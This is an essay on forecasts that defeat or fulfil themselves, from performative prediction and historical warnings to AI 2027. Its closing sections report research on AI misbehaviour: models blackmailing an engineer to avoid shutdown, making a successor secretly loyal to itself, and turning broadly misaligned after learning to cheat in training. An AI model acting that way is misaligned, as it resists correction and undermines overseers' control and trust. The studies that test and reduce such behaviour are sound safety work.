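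Setting p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.8, so the only accurate published forecast is 50%. If silence has the same effect as a published 0%, a forecaster who privately predicts 80% will be right. Publishing that forecast lowers the risk to 32%, which makes the forecast badly wrong. Accuracy and good results can therefore conflict, since people are safer after the wrong forecast of 80% than after the correct one of 50%.

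This conflict tempts forecasters to exaggerate. In this example, a forecaster who cared only about preventing the disaster would publish 100%. But people who notice that a forecaster always exaggerates will stop reacting, and the true risk will stay near 80% whatever the forecaster publishes. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) models people who face a shared danger and decide whether to trust forecasts based on how accurate past ones were. Accuracy is useful in this model because it earns trust, but searching for stable and accurate forecasts was very likely to lead to the worst result for the group as a whole.

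### How hard it is to find the correct number

The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know f, including how much the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn it.

Trial and error sometimes finds the correct forecast. A forecaster who starts at 80% in the example, and each time publishes the risk that the last forecast produced, goes from 80% to 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%. The forecasts approach 50% because each is 0.6 times as far from it as the one before. If people reacted more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would still be correct. The method also requires measuring the true risk over many rounds, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that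 happens once or not at all.

Palacio-Vera has a more hopeful result for some situations. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people are hermits, forecasters who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one without knowing how far people will believe it. In a group made up only of trackers, a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible, so the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed.

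The theorem's other weak point is its assumption that f is continuous. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think real social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative.

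A reader's comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives a good reason to side with Grunberg when the forecast is a probability. A parliament either passes a law or doesn't, but the chance that it passes the law can rise smoothly as the forecast gets worse. Problems arise when a forecaster has to name a single winner, or when somebody is determined to prove the forecast wrong. The comment's example is a friend who deliberately runs a half marathon in a different time from the one you predicted.

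### No correct forecast, or two

A fixed trigger can also cause a jump in the true risk. Suppose a government will act against a danger only if the published risk is 50% or more, and the true risk is 10% if it acts and 90% if it doesn't. The reverse happens with a danger that people fight only while they have hope. They work hard if the published risk is below 50%, which brings the true risk down to 10%, but they give up if it is 50% or more, which leaves the true risk at 90%.

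| | True risk if the forecast is below 50% | True risk if the forecast is 50% or more | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High forecasts make the government act** | 90% | 10% | None |
| **High forecasts make people give up** | 10% | 90% | 10% and 90% |

The forecaster can't be right about the first danger, because any forecast below 50% leads to a risk of 90%, and any forecast of 50% or higher leads to a risk of 10%.

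For the second danger, a forecast of 10% risk and a forecast of 90% risk would each be correct if published, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either. The 90% forecast would be correct because people who read it would apply the redundancy argument and give up on safety work. Publishing it would therefore cause most of the risk, even though the forecast was accurate. Since both forecasts would be honest, the forecaster has every reason to publish 10%.

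Forecasters can partly escape the first problem by choosing at random. Suppose a forecaster faces many such dangers and publishes 49% for half of them and 50% for the rest, for an average forecast of 49.5%. The government ignores the first half, which have a risk of 90%, and acts on the second half, which have a risk of 10%, so the average risk is 50%. The forecasts are almost right on average, but each is off by about 40 percentage points. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general result. An algorithm that chooses at random among forecasting rules it has learned can pass a wide range of accuracy tests, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. But it needs many observations of their reactions.

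### Performative prediction

Perdomo's result belongs to a branch of machine learning that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which defines a performative prediction as one that influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data, which changes the bank's decisions and therefore the data again.

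Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a model whose predictions change what it predicts. The model is performatively stable if no other model would have made better predictions on the data that appear after people react to it. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error of all models, with each model judged on the data that its own use would produce. Stability therefore does not account for how people would have reacted to a different model.

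The difference is easiest to see with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the published forecast, adapted from their example. If someone publishes a probability p of heads, the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.2p. The forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Published chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average score |
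|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 75% | 0.1875 |
| **83.3%** | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast, 75%, is exactly right, since no other number fits the resulting tosses better. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, even though that is too high. Publishing it makes heads more common, so the coin becomes more predictable, which reduces error slightly more than the exaggeration increases it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these as two ways to predict well. A forecaster can learn how the world is, or can steer it towards a state that is easier to predict. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, since the data they produce never count against them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model can be far from optimal. Stable and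 optimal models are close together if people react only mildly to forecasts and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, much as the forecasts in the disaster example approached 50%.

If an event always becomes exactly as likely as the published forecast, every forecast is correct. Yet a forecast of 50% gets the worst possible average score, while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect one. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of calibration, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, and still score as badly as the 50% forecast does here.

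"Optimal" here means only best by the chosen measure of error. In the disaster example, 50% is both the stable forecast and the optimal one under the squared score, but it isn't the forecast that makes people safest. If forecasters lost points for disasters instead of for errors, the optimal forecast would be 100%. So someone has to decide what forecasts are for before anyone can calculate which is best.

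Forecasts about AI resemble Simon's election polls more than the bank's model. Most are single public numbers about one shared future, so nobody can collect thousands of cases and retrain a model on them.

### Sleepwalk bias

If people react to warnings of disaster, forecasters ought to allow for it. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that they often don't, and that they write as if everyone will sleepwalk into the disaster, when people under pressure usually act with determination and ingenuity. Schubert attributes this to two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and forecasters often fail to separate predictions from warnings.

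A prediction, in this sense, is what the forecaster would bet on. A warning is a kind of conditional forecast. It describes what will happen unless people take suitable action, so it isn't wrong if they act and the disaster never comes. Someone who mistakes a warning for a prediction will find it too pessimistic.

Schubert also points out that the confusion may be useful. Everyone knows that people will respond to a serious danger, so a warning about what would happen if they did nothing is easy to ignore. A high probability of disaster that takes everything into account is more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists face this difficulty. Their papers are usually more cautious than their statements in the popular media, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that accounted for people's efforts would reduce the worry that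 motivates them.

One reader objected to Schubert that some societies do sleepwalk, and gave examples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and its crew still didn't fill the lifeboats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that the authorities had the economy under control. Schubert answered that his claim is about averages, and that people do sleepwalk, but less often than forecasters expect.

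Lists of examples cannot settle this, because failed prophecies of doom and disasters that somebody foresaw are both easy to collect. Another reader suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but noted how hard that would be.

In later additions to the essay, Schubert lists conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. The disaster may arrive too fast for people to react, it may be hard to see coming, or voters may have more urgent concerns. The people who would have to act may be in conflict or able to leave the work to others, and the problem may be harder to solve than it first seemed. Schubert gives AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to see coming. Because these conditions vary, a forecaster shouldn't apply the same average discount for human effort to every danger.

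Schubert also warns that an optimistic forecast can defeat itself, like the 2% forecast that led ten companies to stop their safety work.

### The year-2000 bug

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been a false alarm, or people may have prevented the disaster. Three famous forecasts show how one might tell which.

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the experts had invented the problem.

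The Y2K bug had already caused failures by 1997, when a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers found more faults by setting computers' clocks forward, and repaired them before 2000. Some faults remained, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculate women's ages after the date changed. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

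Merton's kind of comparison suggests the opposite. Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious problems. This may be partly because they depended less on computers, or used foreign software that others had already repaired. But if the most alarming forecasts had been right, countries that prepared so little should have suffered much more. The repairs therefore explain why many individual programs kept working, but they probably didn't prevent the collapse of civilisation, which was never likely. Some of the money was probably wasted on faults that people could have fixed cheaply after they appeared.

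The Y2K bug also lacked most of the conditions under which people fail to act on a warning. Everyone knew when it would hit, and a company that did nothing would suffer from the failure of its own systems.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is a much clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it until it phased out CFCs almost completely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

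Part of the original forecast came true first, so it can't reasonably be called exaggerated. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, worse than models had predicted. Two years later, measurements from research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose.

A NASA-led team simulated what would have happened without the treaty if CFC production had kept growing, and reported in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That is only a model, but later measurements of one banned gas, CFC-11, provided a small test in the real atmosphere. From about 2012 the amount of CFC-11 fell more slowly than expected, and scientists traced much of the excess to new emissions from eastern China. The faster decline resumed when those emissions dropped a few years later, so the concentration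 of the gas depended on whether people obeyed the ban.

The forecast's share of the credit is less certain, because by 1987 governments were also reacting to damage that scientists had already measured. But governments were reacting to the forecast when the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and when countries agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer two months before the British paper appeared.

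### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel had also built some. Today there are nine nuclear powers.

Kennedy had qualified his warning with "unless we are successful", so the low number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove it wrong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and most countries without nuclear weapons eventually promised under it not to acquire them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to stop their secret work towards a bomb. These two cases are the best evidence that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mattered, because both governments had already started.

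Other countries might have held back anyway. Forecasts of the time were based largely on which countries could build a nuclear bomb, and many that could had little wish to. Sweden spent years exploring the idea but gave it up in the 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, partly because of the cost. A forecast that assumed countries would build a bomb if they could would have overestimated the number of nuclear powers even if nobody had reacted to it.

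Comparing countries inside and outside the treaty can exaggerate its effect, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has a good reason not to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons, but wanting those weapons may also be why they are outside the treaty. The same kind of confounding spoiled the forecast about an AI pause. Pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, but nobody knows how many of Kennedy's fifteen or twenty nuclear powers would have existed without it.

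## Whether AI forecasts help to fulfil themselves

Forecasts about the ozone layer and nuclear weapons led people to try to prevent what the forecasters feared. Some critics think AI forecasts make the feared outcome more likely. A forecast of powerful AI could draw money and rivals into the race to build it, discourage people who might have made it safer, or become training text from which AI models learn to misbehave. If any of these effects is large, forecasters cause part of the danger they describe, and readers who give up on safety work because of a forecast add to it.

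### Moore's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years. Chipmakers kept up roughly that pace for decades, and Moore came to describe his prediction, known as Moore's law, as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

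The prediction could help to fulfil itself because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. A chipmaker needs new machines, materials and design software from other firms at about the same time. A supplier has no customers yet if it finishes two years early, and may have lost them if it finishes two years late. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each part of the process had to achieve, and by which year, to keep the trend going. Each firm, a "tracker" in Palacio-Vera's terms, could aim for a date because it expected the others to aim for it too. It also expected its rivals to overtake it if it planned for slower progress.

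The target can't explain the whole trend, though. Moore drew the line through data that predated the law, and the roadmaps came almost thirty years later. The target also couldn't keep the trend going when the engineering became too hard. Intel planned to sell its "10-nanometre" chips from about 2016, but didn't produce them in large numbers until 2019. Moore's law probably made progress steadier and somewhat faster, but we can't compare it with progress in a chip industry that had no such law.

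AI companies also have rivals who might overtake them, so a forecast of fast progress could make them hurry. But they keep most of their plans secret and have no shared roadmap like the chip industry's, so a forecast does less to coordinate their work.

### Investors and rivals

Even a warning about AI can attract people who want to build it. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, links to a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky had long warned that AGI could kill everyone, but Altman wrote that he had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people in the industry interested in it.

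Another example suggested in the same discussion is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to conclude that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected companies to build computing clusters costing up to a trillion dollars, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

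A forecast that AGI will come soon could speed up AI through investment. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 will pay more for a share of an AI company than someone who expects it in 2050. The company can then buy more chips and may reach AGI sooner. Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher who studies AI's effects on society, describes a similar process in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, in which excitement about a technology attracts venture capital and the technology then wins the market because of the money.

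The forecast could also start a race between countries that would both rather avoid one. Suppose two countries must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table shows how much one country values each result.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 1 |

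If p is the chance that the other country will race, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so racing is better when p is more than 50%. Two countries that both put the chance at 40% will hold back, but if they read an influential essay and raise their estimates to 60%, both will race and the essay will appear to have been right.

The result depends on the 3 in the table, which is the value to a country of winning the race against a rival that holds back. If that value were 5, the country would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the essay would make no difference. So people who blame forecasters for a race have to believe that the rivals could otherwise have trusted each other enough to hold back.

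It is also hard to tell how much of the spending after *Situational Awareness* was due to the essay. In March 2024, three months before it appeared, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre that might cost $100 billion. A forecaster who has worked at an AI company may predict its spending correctly because they know its plans. Those plans then cause both the forecast and the spending, which is another case of confounding.

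### The dispute over AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and became the main target of this criticism. It describes an American and a Chinese company racing to build better AI, and has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, the American company slows down and humanity settles the solar system.

Huang objected that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the scenario's precise detail and its authors' forecasting credentials made one future look almost inevitable, especially to readers new to AI. The authors said they hoped the scenario wouldn't happen, but Huang complained that they put this in a footnote. She argued that if they wanted to prevent it, they should have shown readers where people could change the result.

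Huang also found it hard to connect particular events in the story to the research behind them. AI 2027 told readers that its estimates were very uncertain, but she replied that even if almost any line would fit within the margin of error, drawing one fixes it in people's minds. People can change the result in the scenario, because its endings diverge when a committee votes on whether to slow down. But Huang thought it bleak that a vote of six to four should decide between extinction and a flourishing civilisation. Most readers will never sit on such a committee, so the scenario gives them nothing to do.

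Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, answered these points in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. He said that AI 2027 describes one of many possible futures, and that events are extremely unlikely to follow it exactly. It was still the authors' best guess, and they expected the real future to resemble it in broad terms. They wanted other people to write more scenarios so that readers would see the full range of possibilities, but their scenario contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

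Kokotajlo took the effect on investment more seriously. AI companies might use AI 2027 to raise money, or to justify neglecting safety because China or a less careful company would otherwise win. He said he had lost some sleep over this, but thought that such companies would find another excuse if AI 2027 didn't exist. He also thought the benefit of warning the public was much larger than this harm. He compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, for fear that the driver will accelerate.

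The reply about excuses amounts to saying that the race would have happened without the forecast, just as regulators were going to close the bank anyway. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 came out. But if one scenario has little effect on companies, it may also have little effect on governments and the public. Kokotajlo needs a reason to expect it to influence them more than it influences companies. One possible reason is that the companies had already thought hard about AGI and had a large financial interest in building it, whereas most other people had barely considered it.

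Huang reports another reply, that people will understand recommendations better once they have seen where events are heading by default. She thought the authors should have waited and published the scenario and recommendations together. The recommendations, *AI 2040*, came out 15 months after the scenario.

The words "by default" also leave it unclear what kind of forecast AI 2027 was. They suggest a warning in Schubert's sense, but a best guess is a prediction and implies that people probably won't act. Readers who took it as a prediction had more reason to feel resigned than those who took it as a warning. Neither side has good evidence about how readers took it. Kokotajlo said most people did not seem to think the authors were certain, while Huang mentioned a friend in AI safety who found the scenario depressing and discouraging. Others read it mainly as a story about the danger of losing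 to China, the reading most likely to encourage a race.

### How people react to lopsided odds

Better evidence about resignation comes from other subjects, such as elections. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, according to an article for Good Authority, a political science site. After she lost, Clinton said that people had apologised to her for not voting because they hadn't thought she needed their votes.

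Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts can have this effect. They first ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of more than 4,000 American adults. Each person saw a forecast for an imaginary election, given as a candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who saw only the chance of winning were much more certain who would win than people who saw an equivalent vote share with its margin of error.

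Messing's *Projecting confidence* suggests that this happens partly because a small lead in votes corresponds to a large lead in probability. For example, suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The candidate then has an 84% chance of winning, which rises to 98% if the forecast is 54% of the vote. Someone used to reading polls, where 84% would be a landslide, may not realise how close the race is.

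The researchers then used a game to test whether forecasts change behaviour. Players could pay to vote for their team, and they gained money if it won and lost money if it didn't. They voted less often when the forecast gave either team a very high chance of winning, a finding that Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* also describes. The drop was a few percentage points, and forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, the researchers say their work can't establish whether forecasts decided the 2016 election. Turnout was slightly higher that year than in 2012, so any drop in voting that forecasts caused among Clinton supporters isn't visible in the national total.

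The game involves both attitudes behind the redundancy argument, because players stayed away when their team seemed certain to win and when it seemed certain to lose. But staying away can be sensible for a player who cares only about money, since one vote matters only if it changes who wins, which is unlikely when one team is far ahead. Election odds are therefore a fairly good guide to the value of one more vote, but Ana's and Ben's identical forecasts showed that an AI risk forecast isn't a similar guide to the value of safety work. People used to elections may treat the two kinds of forecast alike.

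### Coming to accept what seems certain

People may also stop opposing something because they persuade themselves that it isn't so bad. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested this shortly before the 2000 American election. The researchers gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then asked how desirable each presidency would be. Committed Democrats and Republicans rated a presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if the winner wouldn't be their candidate. People without a party showed no such effect.

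In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a partial smoking ban in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration as president. In each case, people rationalised the change more once it had taken effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes Laurin's explanation that people change how they see an event to feel better about it, and do this more once it has happened than while they are expecting it.

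These field studies examined real changes, and Laurin had registered the plan for one of them in advance. But she couldn't assign some people to live under a ban and others not to, so other events in the same few days could have affected the answers. The size of the effect also varies. The association notes in *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court protected them in 1973, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

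If the same happens with AI, a forecast that AGI is certain could make people like the idea more, and its arrival could weaken opposition further. The effect could also help safety, because a law requiring companies to test their models might face strong opposition until it takes effect and then quickly come to seem reasonable. Laurin's results are a reason to expect people to accept whichever comes first, the technology or the rules.

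### Gloomy messages about the climate and AI

Climate researchers have tested alarming messages on a much larger scale. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tried 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A bleak description of the consequences of climate change was the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, which takes little effort. Sharing rose by about 12 percentage points. But the same description made people do less of a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted.

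Describing a disaster is different from saying that nobody can prevent it. In *Unstoppable climate change?*, Mayer and Smith (2019) used surveys from several countries to study the belief that it is too late to stop climate change. People who held this belief were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay for climate measures. The surveys can't show whether the belief came before the unwillingness, because people who don't want to pay have a reason to decide that paying is useless.

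Optimism can reduce effort as well. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016), some people read that the world was making progress on carbon emissions and others read a pessimistic message. Those who read about progress were less worried and saw less risk, which weakened their motivation to cut emissions.

The largest experiments on messages about AI risk tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, not whether forecasts help to fulfil themselves. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less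 concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the present harms overall.

That is good evidence against the distraction theory, but Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not effort. Someone can be very concerned about a disaster and do nothing because they believe it can't be stopped. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the idea that AI doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", according to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. That belief could fulfil itself only if it discouraged people whose work would have mattered, and none of these experiments studied those people.

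AI professionals differ from the participants in ways that probably make them harder to discourage. A safety researcher may be one of a few people working on a problem, while a voter is one of millions. The researcher also earns a salary for the work, talks daily to colleagues who think it is worthwhile, and can read the assumptions behind a forecast instead of only a headline. But the work is hard and takes years, so it is more like the tree-planting task than sharing a post. Researchers also face decisions that voters don't, such as whether to join a company building the technology on the grounds that someone will build it anyway.

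Asking people who work in AI safety would underestimate how much forecasts discourage people. Many joined because alarming forecasts worried them, and those who lost hope may have left or never joined. A better test would recruit students or engineers who are considering such work, show some an unconditional forecast and others the same forecast with an estimate of what people could change, and count how many in each group later applied. It should count applications because the climate results suggest that people's willingness to spread a warning doesn't predict how hard they will work.

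### AI that learns from predictions about AI

The third way a forecast might fulfil itself is peculiar to AI, because AI models can learn from the predictions people make about them. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, including science fiction about murderous robots, research papers on deception and scenarios such as AI 2027. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into a helpful assistant. If it has learned that AI assistants in stories usually betray people, it might behave the same way when it acts as an assistant.

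Alexander Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) brought this hypothesis to wide attention among safety researchers. Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, proposed measuring the effect and then testing remedies, such as removing the harmful text or adding more text about AI that behaves well. Turner has also called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

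Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary web text, and another used text in which most discussion of AI had been replaced with other text. The last two used the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly (for one version) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

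The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in AI 2027, they asked whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Harmful choices in situations the documents covered | Harmful choices in other situations |
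|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Documents about AI behaving badly added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Documents about AI behaving well added** | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI therefore did affect the models' choices, but the effect of the bad examples was surprisingly small. Adding them raised harmful choices by six percentage points in situations the documents covered and made no difference in others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but this can't be attributed to forecasts alone, because the filter removed over 9% of the pretraining text, including neutral articles and stories about evil robots. The filtered model may also have learned too little about these situations to identify why an AI might misbehave.

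The good examples worked best, and many of them described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Text about how AI might go wrong can evidently still improve a model's behaviour if it also shows an AI choosing well.

After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made harmful choices 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on examples of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has been trained on examples of it early. In other runs, they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, and the harm persisted after post-training.

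### Whether the effect lasts in larger models

That experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones and measured their choices with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI and another on 230,000 about bad AI, and gave a third neither. They then taught all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might hide the difference.

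On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the copy trained on text about good AI and the copy trained on text about bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and often better than the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ on average. The researchers suspect that training on text about misalignment of any kind makes the subject more noticeable to a model, which may help it learn good behaviour later.

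Anthropic's experience gives more support to Turner. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training had covered conversations but not situations where the model acted as an agent. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. In a similar test, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

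The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) overstates the conclusion. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated harmful behaviour in their tests without using stories, by training a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical problems.

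Later experiments suggest that post-training can easily override what a model reads beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented world in which models choose crews for trading ships. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair but costly charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

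Baines and colleagues found that a few examples of greed can cancel the effect of 190 million tokens about fairness, and that a model that had learned to put profit first also changed after a few examples of following the charter. A few examples of good behaviour might therefore cancel the effect of a great many frightening stories. That is reassuring about forecasts, but less so for companies that hope to make AI safe by training it on better text.

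However, some associations from pretraining seem harder to remove. Models that learn to cheat in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by adding documents that described this kind of cheating as acceptable, then training the models in settings where they could cheat. The models spoke favourably of cheating but still became broadly misaligned. Telling the models during the later training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding documents can predictably create new associations, but that old ones are hard to replace this way.

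Researchers also disagree about whether it matters when in training a model reads something. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples near the end of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a different method, which adds short first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of the training documents. Adding the reflections from the start improved the models' choices in dilemmas about AI risk, but adding them only in midtraining did not. If early reading matters more, companies can't fix the problem cheaply at the end of training.

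### Whether forecasters should keep quiet

Kokotajlo and colleagues reply to Turner in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and will matter even more as companies spend more on it. They also argue that anything they write is too small a part of the training data to matter much. The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this, because it took about 5.5 billion added tokens about bad AI to get an increase of six percentage points. If a scenario and its appendices came to 50,000 tokens, matching that would take 110,000 texts of the same length. A famous scenario also inspires articles and arguments that repeat its ideas, but probably not on that scale.

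The reply about post-training is weaker for situations that post-training didn't cover. A reader of the group's essay objected that a model might fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation its developers didn't prepare it for. Kutasov and colleagues later reached much the same view of the blackmail. The first superintelligent systems would face many situations nobody had prepared them for.

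Kokotajlo's main reply, in the interview with Sun, is that nobody should trust an AI whose loyalty depends on whether it has read a frightening story. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a moon rocket with raccoons in its machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board, because engineers who let raccoons in have probably missed other faults.

This is good advice for anyone deciding whether to use such a system, but it doesn't show that forecasts are harmless. A company under pressure from rivals might launch the rocket anyway, and AI 2027 itself describes companies taking such risks. A forecast could then contribute to a disaster that a more careful company would have avoided. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, Turner similarly said that public discussion of misalignment does some harm if the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about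 it.

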